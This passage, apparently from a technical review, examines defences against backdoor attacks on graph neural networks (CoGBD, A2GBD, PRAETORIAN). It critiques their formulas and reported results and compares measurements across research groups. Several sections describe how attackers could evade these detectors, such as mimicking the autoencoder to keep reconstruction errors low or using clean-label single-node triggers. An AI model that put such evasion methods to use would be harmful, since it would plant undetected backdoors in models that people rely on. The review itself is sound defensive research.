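| Poisoned, GTA | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
| Poisoned, UGBA | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
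| Poisoned, DPGBA | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |
| Trigger nodes, GTA | −0.117 | −0.046 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| Trigger nodes, UGBA | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.800 |
| Trigger nodes, DPGBA | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |
| Clean (SPEAR) | 0.176 | 0.264 | 0.320 | 0.814 |
| Poisoned, SPEAR | 0.121 | 0.089 | 0.310 | 0.085 |

Poisoned nodes and trigger nodes always average lower than clean nodes, but the gap varies widely. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's poisoned nodes average 0.0852 and clean nodes 0.8143. On Flickr the averages are 0.3098 and 0.3201, a difference of 3%. The paper doesn't report how much individual nodes vary around these averages, so even the larger gaps on Cora might not separate the groups well.

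CoGBD nevertheless found every SPEAR node on Flickr. On OGB-arxiv it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes, whose homophily is close to normal, but only 69% of DPGBA's, whose homophily is far below normal. If CoGBD detected nodes by low homophily alone, DPGBA's should have been easier to find, so it must be responding to something else as well.

### Three reconstruction errors

CoGBD doesn't threshold homophily directly. Like OD, it trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph and looks for nodes that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A two-layer GCN encodes each node, and two small networks then use the encoding to reconstruct the node's features $x_i$ and the combined features of its neighbours, $m_i$. With reconstructions $\hat x_i$ and $\hat m_i$, the node's error is

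$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat x_i\|_2^2 + \alpha\|m_i - \hat m_i\|_2^2 + \beta\|x_i - \hat m_i\|_2^2$$

The first term measures how unusual the node itself is, and the second measures how unusual its neighbourhood is. Only the third term, which compares the node with its reconstructed neighbourhood, corresponds to homophily.

This example sets $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and assumes the autoencoder has learned the common pattern and returns $\hat x = (1, 0.9, 0.3)$ and $\hat m = (0.8, 0.6, 0.2)$ in each case. The clean node (1, 1, 0) has an error of 0.34. With the feature trigger, its features are (1, 1, 5) and its error is 45.3, almost all from the first and third terms. With the attached trigger, the node's own features are normal and its neighbourhood is only slightly unusual, so the error is 1.3.

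These are squared distances, so they grow with the size of the features. That may be why CoGBD, like OD, finds UGBA's trigger nodes.

OD's autoencoder reconstructs the edge, or absence of an edge, between every pair of nodes, and the training part of OGB-arxiv has about 9 billion pairs. CoGBD reconstructs only features and neighbourhoods, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges.

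An ablation on OGB-arxiv shows which attacks need which term:

| Version | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the node term | 0.00% | 55.66% | 0.08% | 0.00% |
| Without the neighbourhood term | 0.06% | 42.74% | 78.46% | 0.72% |
| Without the homophily term | 23.00% | 54.16% | 79.31% | 0.00% |
| All three | 0.00% | 2.88% | 0.06% | 0.00% |

The values are ASRs after the defence. Removing the homophily term makes no difference to the ASR of SPEAR, the attack that motivated the method, but it lets through the attached triggers that older defences were designed to stop.

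### Cutting edges and unlearning labels

The defence then has three steps:

1. Rank all nodes by $e_i$ and flag the top 3%.
2. Treat the flagged nodes without labels as trigger nodes and delete their edges. Treat those with labels as poisoned nodes.
3. Train a new classifier that learns the ordinary labels and unlearns those of the flagged nodes.

The second step works because attackers label the nodes they poison but not the trigger nodes they add. CoGBD doesn't have to infer the target class, since it unlearns whatever label each flagged node carries. That should help against attacks with several target classes, which RIGBD could handle poorly, but the experiments don't include such an attack. At test time CoGBD uses only the new classifier, so it doesn't have to delete nodes that contain feature triggers.

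The price is that a clean node on the list loses its edges or teaches the classifier to reject a correct label. Under SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, the attacker poisons 565 nodes and the detector flags at least 4,060, so at most 14% of the flagged nodes are really poisoned. CoGBD therefore weights the nodes:

$$\sum_{v_i\in \mathcal{V}_L} (1-s_i)^a\,\ell(f(v_i),y_i) \;-\; \lambda\sum_{v_i\in \mathcal{V}_s} s_i^{\,b}\,\ell(f(v_i),y_i)$$

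Here $\mathcal{V}_L$ contains the labelled nodes and $\mathcal{V}_s$ the labelled suspects, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the unlearning, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed. The score $s_i$ should be near 1 for suspicious nodes. The published formula is

$$s_i = \sigma\left(-\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\tau\,\sigma_e}\right)$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, $\tau$ is a temperature, and the outer $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

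The minus sign reverses the intended effect. With $\tau = 0.5$, a node three standard deviations above the mean gets $s_i = 0.002$, so the classifier would barely unlearn its label. Without the minus sign, the score is 0.998. According to the accompanying explanation, larger scores mean stronger deviation, so the sign is probably a misprint, but the paper doesn't link to any code that would confirm this.

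The paper also gets the effect of $\tau$ backwards. It says small values produce scores that barely distinguish nodes and large values produce overly sharp penalties, but a smaller temperature makes the sigmoid sharper. Under the UGBA attack on OGB-arxiv, the attack success rate was about 6% at both $\tau = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, and the paper recommends values from 0.4 to 0.6.

Weighting mainly protects accuracy. Without it, ASR on OGB-arxiv was still at most 4.4%, but clean accuracy was 1.8 to 4.6 points lower.

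### CoGBD's results

The experiments poisoned 40 nodes on Cora, 160 on Pubmed and Flickr, and 565 on OGB-arxiv. ASR before and after the defence was:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 99.78% → 0.00% | 97.40% → 0.89% | 100.00% → 0.00% | 92.72% → 0.00% |
| UGBA | 99.63% → 0.00% | 99.52% → 1.12% | 98.83% → 0.00% | 99.14% → 2.88% |
| DPGBA | 96.61% → 0.00% | 99.03% → 0.00% | 99.98% → 0.00% | 96.75% → 0.06% |
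| SPEAR | 97.27% → 0.00% | 92.84% → 7.27% | 100.00% → 0.00% | 96.56% → 0.00% |

The highest remaining ASR is 7.27%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one point. On graphs with no attack, CoGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points. As with RIGBD, the many ASRs of zero suggest that the new classifier does not predict the target class when something like a trigger is present.

The Flickr results with a GAT as the final classifier are weak evidence for the defence. Clean accuracy was 40.35% under all four attacks, which is exactly the pattern a classifier would produce if it put every clean node in the same class. In that case, the ASR of zero would not show that the defence had removed the backdoor.

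On OGB-arxiv, the detector found 100% of the poisoned nodes under GTA and SPEAR, 91% under UGBA and 86% under DPGBA. Other experiments in the paper with the same number of poisoned nodes and the same trigger size give different values, including one where the detector's recall against UGBA is 65.55%.

An attack can fail even when the detector's recall is low. When the detector flagged only 1% of nodes, it found none of UGBA's poisoned nodes but all of its trigger nodes, and cutting the triggers' edges before training was enough to keep ASR at zero. Flagging too many nodes can do harm, however. When the detector flagged 10%, it found every poisoned and trigger node under GTA, but ASR rose to 24%.

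A feature trigger adds no edges that could be cut, so the defence depends entirely on unlearning. The detector found 90% of SPEAR's poisoned nodes even when the attack changed a single feature. When SPEAR poisoned 1,017 nodes instead of 565, recall fell to 77% and ASR was 3.9%.

The paper doesn't explain how a defender would choose $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$. Its search ranges allow 8,910 combinations, and, as with MAD, the defender can't measure ASR to choose among them.

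### More nodes found than flagged

On Cora, the reported recall is higher than is possible if the detector flags 3% of nodes. The training graph has 2,286 nodes, including 120 trigger nodes, so the detector should flag 69. But 160 nodes are malicious (the trigger nodes and 40 poisoned nodes), so it could find at most 43% of them.

The appendix gives recall separately for poisoned nodes and trigger nodes:

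| Attack on Cora | Poisoned nodes found | Trigger nodes found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.00% of 40 | 33.33% of 120 | 80 |
| UGBA | 80.00% of 40 | 70.83% of 120 | 117 |
| DPGBA | 74.24% of 40 | 64.17% of 120 | 107 |

Part of the discrepancy may arise because the detector flags 3% of all nodes, including test nodes, rather than 3% of the training graph. On Pubmed, the recalls under DPGBA imply that it found 605 malicious nodes, which is more than 3% of the training graph (488) but just within 3% of all nodes (606). On Cora, counting all nodes raises the maximum to 85, which is enough for GTA but not for the other two attacks. For UGBA, the detector must have flagged at least 4.1% of all nodes.

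Some of the Cora results therefore probably come from a threshold chosen to suit the attack, though this doesn't invalidate the low attack success rates.

The 33.33% recall for GTA on Cora and Flickr and for UGBA on Pubmed and Flickr probably means that the detector found exactly one node in every three-node trigger. If that node is the one linked to the poisoned node, deleting its edges detaches the whole trigger, so missing the other two does no harm. The paper instead attributes low recall to stealthier triggers.

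### Dissimilar neighbours and attackers who preserve homophily

All four graphs in the CoGBD experiments have positive average homophily, and the paper reports no test on a graph where linked nodes normally differ. The RIGBD experiments included one such benchmark, Texas.

On such a graph, the third error would be large for clean nodes too. The first two might still work, because an autoencoder can learn that a certain kind of node usually has a certain kind of neighbour even if their features are very different. The defender would then have to lower $\beta$, but on OGB-arxiv the defence failed against DPGBA without the third error. This is a particular concern in fraud networks, where a fraudster who deals mostly with honest customers is expected to differ from them, and CoGBD might unlearn the fraudster's correct label.

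The paper doesn't test an attacker who deliberately preserves homophily either. UGBA comes closest, since it penalises dissimilarity along every edge in the trigger. (CoGBD's appendix describes the penalty as covering only the edge to the poisoned node.) UGBA's trigger nodes were still easy to find, so matching the direction of the neighbours' features is not enough to avoid detection. An attacker would also have to keep the reconstruction errors low, and could do this by training a copy of CoGBD's autoencoder on the same graph and adding its errors to the attack's loss. DPGBA used a similar approach to get past OD.

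Clean-label attacks are missing too. They shouldn't make the poisoned nodes harder to find, because the autoencoder ignores labels, but unlearning would push the classifier away from correct labels.

### A2GBD lets an agent choose the repair

*A2GBD* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published a month before CoGBD, is also designed to handle both kinds of trigger. It first ranks nodes by how suspicious they look. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, then decides what to do about the highest-ranked nodes. The agent can alter the graph several times before the final classifier is trained on it.

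The ranking combines two scores. One, the information score, is higher for nodes with an unusual number of edges or unusually dense surroundings, and for nodes where a GCN's predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. If two such runs give class probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the disagreement is 0.37. If both give (0.5, 0.5), it is zero, because the predictions are uncertain but consistent.

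The robustness score measures how little a node's representation moves when the graph is slightly disturbed, and is 1 for a node that doesn't move and 0.2 for one that moves by 4 units. Poisoned nodes should move more and score lower. However, the method adds this score to the information score and picks the nodes with the highest totals, which favours stable nodes. Du and colleagues describe the weights in this sum as learnable, so a negative weight on the robustness score could correct this, but they don't say that the weight is negative.

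The agent considers 50 candidate nodes on small graphs and 125 on OGB-arxiv. At each step it sees their scores, the structure around them, its remaining budget and its past actions, and chooses one of three actions:

- **Cut edges.** It removes edges whose similarity, divided by one plus the difference in the two nodes' numbers of edges, is below a threshold.
- **Smooth features.** It moves a node's features towards its neighbours' average.
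- **Soften predictions.** It makes the model's class probabilities more even.

Smoothing is the action that deals with feature triggers, and it uses the same local agreement as CoGBD. Moving the triggered node (1, 1, 5) halfway towards its neighbours' average of (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.9, 0.8, 2.6), which removes about half the trigger in one step. The edge rule is cruder. Two nodes with identical representations score only 0.09 if one has 2 edges and the other has 12, so the agent may cut clean edges to well-connected nodes. Softening can't lower ASR by itself, because it doesn't change the most likely class.

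The agent's reward rises when ASR falls and clean accuracy is preserved, and each intervention reduces it. The defender therefore has to measure ASR. Du and colleagues say they estimate it from a small validation set and the model's confidence, without knowing the trigger, but they don't explain how.

The paper is also inconsistent about clean data. According to its description of the ranking, the GCN first trains on a clean, unpoisoned graph, but according to the experimental section, no defence had access to one. A defender with a clean, labelled version of the graph could simply train the classifier on it.

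In the paper's experiments, A2GBD lowered the attack success rate of GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR to 0.70% or less on Cora, Pubmed, OGB-arxiv and Citeseer (another citation network), and clean accuracy fell by at most about three points. For SPEAR on OGB-arxiv, the attack success rate fell from 96.95% to 0.17%.

It's unclear which attack produced these numbers. Du and colleagues say they poisoned each training graph with a mixture of UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR. But a model trained on one mixed graph would have a single clean accuracy, and they report a different one for each attack. GTA isn't in the mixture, yet it succeeds 91% of the time on the undefended Cora model. Their values for Prune and OD against attached triggers on Cora also match the RIGBD paper's to two decimal places, and the RIGBD experiments used graphs poisoned by one attack at a time.

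The reported recall is impossible under the stated settings. On OGB-arxiv, Du and colleagues report finding between 85% and 91% of 565 poisoned nodes, but 125 candidates can include at most 22% of them. An ablation on Cora does little to show that the selection matters, since ASR stayed below 1% (fewer than three of the 271 test nodes carrying triggers) whichever part they removed or replaced.

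## Finding triggers by their influence on predictions

CoGBD and A2GBD look for nodes that don't fit their surroundings, so an attacker can respond by making triggers fit better. PRAETORIAN, published in May 2026 like CoGBD, instead looks for the influence a trigger must have to succeed. To change a node's prediction, a trigger has to outweigh the evidence from that node's own features and ordinary neighbours. Yang and colleagues argue that it can do this through many trigger nodes acting together or through a few very influential ones, and that either approach makes the trigger detectable. PRAETORIAN computes one score for each case.

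### The influence argument

The argument in the paper's appendix starts from the class scores $H_v$ that a model computes for node $v$. For any set $S$ of trigger nodes, $\Delta(S)$ is the change in these scores when the attacker adds $S$ to the clean graph. The proof divides this change into Harsanyi dividends, a tool from game theory for sharing out the result of a joint effort:

$$\Phi_S = \Delta(S) - \sum_{R\subsetneq S}\Phi_R$$

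The dividend of a single node is its effect when added alone. The dividend of a larger set is its effect minus the sum of the dividends of its smaller subsets. Yang and colleagues call the sum of the single-node dividends *external influence* (EI) and the sum of the larger sets' dividends *internal correlation* (IC).

Suppose trigger nodes $a$ and $b$ each raise the target class's score by 1 alone, and together they raise it by 5. The dividends are 1 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 3 for the pair, so EI is 2 and IC is 3.

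The theorem applies when the whole trigger $T$ changes the scores by at least some detectable amount, $\|\Delta(T)\| \ge \Theta$. EI or IC must then have length at least $\Theta/2$, because they add up to $\Delta(T)$, and two vectors shorter than $\Theta/2$ can't add up to one of length $\Theta$ or more.

This is correct, but it holds for any way of splitting a vector in two. It also doesn't compare triggers with clean nodes, which influence their neighbours too. A defender needs the trigger's influence to be unusual, but the theorem assumes that $\Theta$ is large enough to detect. Yang and colleagues take that assumption from the RIGBD paper, where Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned nodes' predictions vary strongly when edges are removed.

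The theorem also doesn't establish the attacker's dilemma. Yang and colleagues claim that spreading the influence over many weak nodes necessarily increases internal correlation (IC), but EI is a sum, so many small influences can make it large without any correlation. If 100 trigger nodes each raise the target score by 0.05 and don't interact, EI is 5 and IC is zero, yet no single node stands out.

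### What the two scores measure

A trigger of 20 nodes has over a million subsets, and the defender knows neither the trigger nor the clean graph. PRAETORIAN therefore replaces EI and IC with two scores it can compute for every node.

For the *external-influence score*, the defender trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides (masks) the features of node $i$, and measures how far the predictions for its neighbours move:

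$$S_{ext}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\left(\text{KL}(p_j,\bar p_j) + \text{JS}(p_j,\bar p_j)\right)$$

Here $p_j$ and $\bar p_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking. KL is the divergence RIGBD uses, and JS (Jensen-Shannon) is a symmetric variant that never exceeds 0.69. If masking a trigger node changes the poisoned node's prediction from (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.10, 0.80, 0.10), the two divergences add up to 2.6. If the trigger node has two other neighbours whose predictions stay the same, its score is 0.9.

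The masking score can differ greatly from EI. EI measures the effect of adding one trigger node to a clean graph, whereas the masking score measures the effect of masking one node while the rest of the trigger stays in place. Suppose either of two trigger nodes can raise the target score by 5 on its own, and together they also raise it by 5. The dividends are 5 for each node and −5 for the pair, so EI is 10, but masking either node changes nothing. If the nodes raise the target score only when both are present, EI is zero, but masking either one removes the whole effect.

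Yang and colleagues concede that masking a node also disturbs its interactions with other nodes, but they argue that this doesn't matter when external influence dominates. External influence dominates in the first of these examples, and the score there is zero.

The *internal-correlation score* comes from a masked autoencoder. During training, the defender replaces the features of 10% of the nodes with a placeholder, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph. Afterwards, the defender masks each candidate node in turn and computes

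$$S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1-\cos(x_i,x_i')\right)^{3}}$$

where $x_i'$ is the reconstruction of the true features $x_i$. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, and 0.99 gives a score of 1,000,000. The published formulas don't rescale these values before combining them with the much smaller external scores, though the code may do so.

Unlike OD and CoGBD, which flag nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly, PRAETORIAN flags nodes that the autoencoder reconstructs well. This is based on the idea that an effective trigger is a distinctive pattern that a model can easily memorise, so the model can reconstruct a masked trigger node from the visible ones. The idea is plausible because Liu and colleagues found that triggers from the same attack resemble each other.

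However, the score measures how predictable a node's features are, whereas IC concerns the model's predictions. A group of nearly identical clean nodes could get a high score without affecting any prediction. Trigger nodes with random features could together flip a prediction and still be impossible to reconstruct. The theorem therefore provides little evidence that PRAETORIAN works, and support for the method comes from the experiments.

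### From scores to suspects

The defender turns the scores into a list of poisoned nodes and trigger nodes as follows:

1. Run the detection with each score separately. Weight each score by the number of poisoned nodes it flags times the number of trigger nodes it flags, and add the two weighted scores.
2. Raise the result to at least the third power, then spread it along the graph's edges, so that a trigger node's high score reaches the labelled node next to it. Ignore edges between training nodes in this step, to stop clean nodes from passing scores to each other.
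3. Test whether the labelled nodes' scores form two separate groups. If they don't, train normally and stop.
4. Sort the scores and find the largest gap within the top 10%. The nodes above the gap are the first suspects.
5. Keep only labels that at least five of these suspects share. If one label remains, treat it as the target class and continue down the list, adding nodes with that label until three nodes in a row have other labels. If several remain, treat each as a separate backdoor.
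6. Search the neighbourhoods of the suspects for other nodes that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring suspect. These are the suspected trigger nodes.

Suppose the highest node scores are 9.1, 8.8, 8.5, 8.2, 7.9, 2.1 and 2.0. The largest gap is between 7.9 and 2.1, so PRAETORIAN treats the first five nodes as suspicious. If all five have the same label, PRAETORIAN goes on to unlearn it. If only four share a label, PRAETORIAN does nothing.

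With the gap, the defender doesn't have to guess how many nodes the attacker poisoned, whereas OD, MAD and CoGBD require that guess. Yang and colleagues also tried flagging a fixed share of nodes on Pubmed. For shares from 1% to 15%, ASR was at least 35%, compared with about 1% when they used the gap, and at most a fifth of the flagged nodes were actually poisoned.

The weights in step 1 are harder to justify, because they favour whichever score flags more nodes, whether or not the flags are correct. A score that flags 10 poisoned nodes and 30 trigger nodes gets a weight of 300, and one that flags five of each gets 25. On Pubmed, these weights still worked better than equal weights against three of the four attacks. For example, DPGBA's ASR was 2.24% instead of 9.55%. The exception was UGBA, whose ASR was slightly higher, at 3.67% instead of 2.25%.

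The five-node minimum means that PRAETORIAN ignores very small attacks. Yang and colleagues reason that a model can't learn a backdoor from one or two examples, but the smallest attack they tested had 10 poisoned nodes.

Steps 3 and 5 should also protect a clean graph, since its scores always have a largest gap too. The experiments don't test PRAETORIAN on a clean graph, although the RIGBD and CoGBD papers both report such a test. Step 3 uses a standard statistic, the bimodality coefficient, which is a weak safeguard because it reaches its highest possible value when one score is extreme and the rest are equal. Raising scores to the third power makes extreme ones more extreme. The five-node rule probably provides most of the protection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that PRAETORIAN might flag hubs and nodes with rare patterns, and that unlearning could then unfairly harm the model's predictions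 for those nodes.

### Unlearning and the main results

PRAETORIAN trains its final classifier on the graph without the suspects, and at the same time unlearns the target class on the suspects in the original graph. The loss is

$$\sum_{v\in \mathcal{V}_F}\ell(f(v),y_v) \;-\; \sum_{v\in \mathcal{V}_P\cup\mathcal{V}_{T}}\ell(f(v),y_t)$$

where $\mathcal{V}_F$ contains the remaining labelled nodes, $\mathcal{V}_P$ the suspected poisoned nodes and $\mathcal{V}_T$ the suspected trigger nodes. RIGBD unlearns only on poisoned nodes. Trigger nodes have no labels, so PRAETORIAN gives them the target class before unlearning it.

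The experiments poisoned 10 nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 160 on Flickr and 565 on OGB-arxiv, with three trigger nodes each, and averaged five runs. ASR before and after the defence was:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | 49.78% → 0.09% | 28.57% → 0.91% | 90.02% → 0.00% | 47.32% → 0.03% |
| GTA | 97.87% → 0.44% | 94.45% → 0.27% | 100.00% → 0.00% | 93.68% → 0.00% |
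| UGBA | 94.13% → 0.89% | 91.78% → 3.67% | 99.96% → 0.00% | 99.03% → 0.05% |
| DPGBA | 94.35% → 0.17% | 95.24% → 2.24% | 91.70% → 0.00% | 92.26% → 0.00% |

The average ASR fell from 85.01% to 0.55%. Average clean accuracy was 68.83%, which is 0.62 points below a GCN trained on a clean graph and 0.94 points above an undefended GCN. The largest loss in accuracy was under GTA on Cora, from 83.56% to 76.89%. The attack caused most of this loss, since the undefended model reached only 75.85%.

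Unlike some earlier papers, this one excludes test nodes that already belong to the target class from the ASR. Its ASRs of zero still look as suspicious as RIGBD's. On Flickr, the defended classifier misclassified more than half the clean nodes but never assigned a node with a trigger to the target class.

On average, the detector found 94.57% of the poisoned nodes with a precision of 98.52%, and 91.20% of the trigger nodes with a precision of 98.64%. It did worst on Pubmed, where it found 70.33% of SBA's trigger nodes and 75.55% of GTA's. At least one reported value must be wrong, because the recall for SBA's poisoned nodes on Cora is given as 99.91%, but with 10 poisoned nodes and five runs, average recall can only change in steps of two percentage points.

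Despite this accuracy, ASR still averaged 66.07% after deleting the detected nodes and retraining normally. Missed nodes explain only part of that. In six of the 16 combinations in the table, the detector found every poisoned node and every trigger node. Even if deletion had no effect in the other ten, ASR in these six would have to average about 44% to produce the overall figure. A model trained with no triggers in its graph must therefore still respond to them at test time, as Zhang and colleagues found for DPGBA on Cora. Unlearning on the poisoned nodes alone lowered ASR further, and unlearning on the trigger nodes as well brought it close to zero.

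The detector is slow because it masks nodes one at a time. Computing the scores took 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv, which is still fairly small compared with a social network.

### What each score misses

Yang and colleagues also ran the whole defence with only one of the two scores. These are the combinations where at least one version left an ASR above 40%:

| Attack and dataset | Internal score only | External score only | Both |
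|---|---|---|---|
| SBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.03% | 48.64% | 0.03% |
| GTA, Flickr | 60.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | 95.99% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| UGBA, Pubmed | 54.40% | 4.08% | 3.67% |
| UGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% |
| DPGBA, Pubmed | 3.72% | 88.13% | 2.24% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |

Across all 16 combinations, the average ASR was 16.3% with the internal score and 25.2% with the external one. At least one score worked in every combination, which is the best evidence for using both.

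The results for GTA and DPGBA fit the paper's explanation. With GTA, often only one trigger node is linked to the poisoned node, so the autoencoder cannot reconstruct that trigger node from others. DPGBA's trigger nodes are all linked to each other, and the trigger still works when the defender masks one of them. This is the redundant case in which EI is high and the external score is low.

The two scores complement each other, but the number of trigger nodes doesn't fully explain which one will work. According to the paper's analysis, UGBA also uses single trigger nodes on OGB-arxiv, so the internal score should fail there. In the results, however, the internal score alone found 91% of the poisoned nodes and the external score found none.

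The detector's performance also depends on its network, which is a GAT by default. With a GCN on Cora, the detector found only 52% of SBA's poisoned nodes and left an ASR of 9.33%. With a GIN, its precision on DPGBA's poisoned nodes fell from 91% to 69%, although ASR stayed below 1%.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong only because nobody has designed an attack against it. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes this problem for adversarial perturbations, which alter a graph to cause errors without planting a backdoor. It covers 49 papers proposing robust GNNs and reports that almost none tested an attack tailored to the defence. When the researchers built such attacks for seven of the defences, all seven were less robust than reported, and an ordinary GCN outperformed some of them.

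PRAETORIAN has been tested against adaptive attacks more than most graph backdoor defences. Yang and colleagues tried five kinds, whereas the RIGBD and CoGBD papers include none.

The attacks that were hardest to detect combined true labels with single-node triggers. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, one such DPGBA variant had an ASR of 53.74% without a defence. PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes and reduced the ASR to 18.09%. Some of the remaining ASR may be a clean model's ordinary response to such triggers, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect, and with 40 poisoned nodes PRAETORIAN reduced the ASR to 0.44%.

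This attack undermines the theorem's assumption, because a trigger on a correctly labelled node doesn't have to change any prediction until test time, after the defender has finished searching for triggers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers who use one-node clean-label triggers can't exceed an ASR of 18.1%. This limit holds for the variants of UGBA and DPGBA they built, which are fairly weak attacks. They report finding no public code for attacks designed from the start to use true labels, and they did not test BA-Logic, which is stronger.

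Noisy triggers evaded PRAETORIAN only in large numbers. On Cora, reaching an ASR of 80% required so many poisoned nodes or trigger nodes that clean accuracy fell by at least 10 points. The abstract presents this drop as a general consequence of evasion, but on Pubmed accuracy fell by only about two points, which a defender with no clean model for comparison could easily miss. Using many noisy nodes with little in common also comes close to the case that the theorem leaves open, in which influence adds up without correlation. Yang and colleagues point out that counting each node's edges would expose such an attack, but PRAETORIAN doesn't include that check and they didn't test it.

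The other adaptive attacks failed:

- An attacker with a full copy of the detector had an ASR of 98.09% before the defence and 0.00% after it. Clean accuracy was only 68.07%, but it was also low without the defence (71.56%), because the triggers disturbed predictions for clean nodes too.
- Attacks with weaker triggers in training than at test time had an ASR of zero after the defence, although in one setting the detector found only 65% of the poisoned nodes.
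- Attacks with several target classes fell from 90.4% to 0.0% for DPGBA and from 96.0% to 2.2% for UGBA.

All these attacks come from PRAETORIAN's designers. No other group appears to have published a rerun of the defence or an attack aimed at it. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer attack against several defences, including OD, RIGBD and A2GBD, but not PRAETORIAN.

### Triggers without trigger nodes

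The theorem's definition of a trigger includes changes to features, but the threat model covers only attackers who attach subgraphs. All the attacks in the experiments attach subgraphs, and none uses a feature trigger.

PRAETORIAN would probably do badly against SPEAR, which alters the poisoned node's own features. When the defender masks that node, the autoencoder has to reconstruct the altered features from ordinary neighbours. It will probably reconstruct them less accurately than it would a clean node's features, so the internal score falls and the node looks less suspicious. The external score leaves out the masked node's own prediction, which SPEAR is designed to change. This score could still rise if the altered features also push neighbouring nodes towards the target class, but nobody has measured whether they do.

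## The same defences measured by three research groups

Three papers measured Prune, OD, GNNGuard and RIGBD against the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks on the same four graphs. They are the RIGBD paper by Zhang and colleagues, the PRAETORIAN paper by Yang and colleagues, and *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which presents CoGBD. Some of their results are close to opposite. All values are ASRs:

| Defence, attack and graph | RIGBD paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
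|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD, GTA, OGB-arxiv | 0.01% | 0.00% | 94.64% |
| RIGBD, UGBA, Cora | 0.01% | 13.21% | 92.53% |
| OD, GTA, Cora | 0.04% | 59.56% | 98.49% |
| Prune, DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | 90.47% | 0.16% | 90.86% |
| GNNGuard, DPGBA, Cora | 85.61% | 89.37% | 18.09% |

Over the three attacks and four graphs, the average ASR with RIGBD was 0.01% in its own paper, 5.1% in the CoGBD paper and 65.1% in the PRAETORIAN paper. With GNNGuard, the average fell from 60.1% to 47.7% to 39.8% in the same order, so the later groups did not get worse results from every rival defence.

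Yang and colleagues also give two figures for the average ASR under existing defences, above 20% in their abstract and at least 35% in their introduction. Their results support the higher figure. With SBA included, the averages were 35.05% for GNNGuard, 53.19% for OD, 55.40% for RIGBD and 62.33% for Prune.

### Differences too small to matter

The three set-ups look very similar on paper, with the same 80 to 20 split, three-node triggers and averages over five runs.

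Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of the disagreement. Across several experiments in the CoGBD paper with 565 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers on OGB-arxiv, GTA's undefended ASR ranged from 92.72% to 100%, and UGBA's ASR under CoGBD ranged from 0.09% to 2.88%. The gaps in the table are ten times as large as these ranges.

Differences in how the groups count successes don't explain the gaps either. Yang and colleagues leave out test nodes that already belong to the target class. An accurate classifier puts those nodes in the target class anyway, so leaving them out should make their ASRs slightly lower than the other groups', but most of their ASRs for RIGBD and OD are higher.

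### The number of poisoned nodes

The groups did poison different numbers of nodes, but only on the two smaller graphs:

| Graph | RIGBD paper | CoGBD paper | PRAETORIAN paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Pubmed | 160 | 160 | 40 |
| Flickr | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 565 | 565 |

This rules out the number of poisoned nodes as the cause of both OGB-arxiv disagreements in the first table. That number also can't explain why the RIGBD and CoGBD papers disagree about OD against GTA on Cora, because both groups poisoned 40 nodes there.

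The number of poisoned nodes may still matter on the small graphs, Cora and Pubmed. Four defences and three attacks give 12 results per graph, or 24 for the two together. The CoGBD and RIGBD papers are within 20 percentage points of each other on 17 of those 24 results, while the CoGBD and PRAETORIAN papers are that close on only eight. On Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where all three papers poisoned the same number of nodes, the counts are 22 and 18 of 24. PRAETORIAN's results therefore differ from CoGBD's by more than 20 points on both pairs of graphs, but much more often on Cora and Pubmed, where PRAETORIAN poisoned fewer nodes.

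Yang and colleagues noticed that their RIGBD results were far from the published ones and offer an explanation in an appendix. In their test with UGBA, RIGBD left an ASR of 0.44% with 40 poisoned nodes and the setting "prune_thr" at 0.5. With 10 poisoned nodes and prune_thr at 0.1, it left 92.44%. The first result is close to the original paper's, which makes a simple coding error less likely. But they changed the number of poisoned nodes and prune_thr together, so the test can't show which change broke the defence. They also don't define prune_thr. On Cora, 0.5 is the similarity that UGBA's designers required of its triggers and 0.1 is roughly Prune's cut-off, so the setting could belong to either UGBA or Prune.

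The two papers report contradictory results for DPGBA. With 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and RIGBD as the defence, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of at most 0.10%, while Yang and colleagues measured 75.48%.

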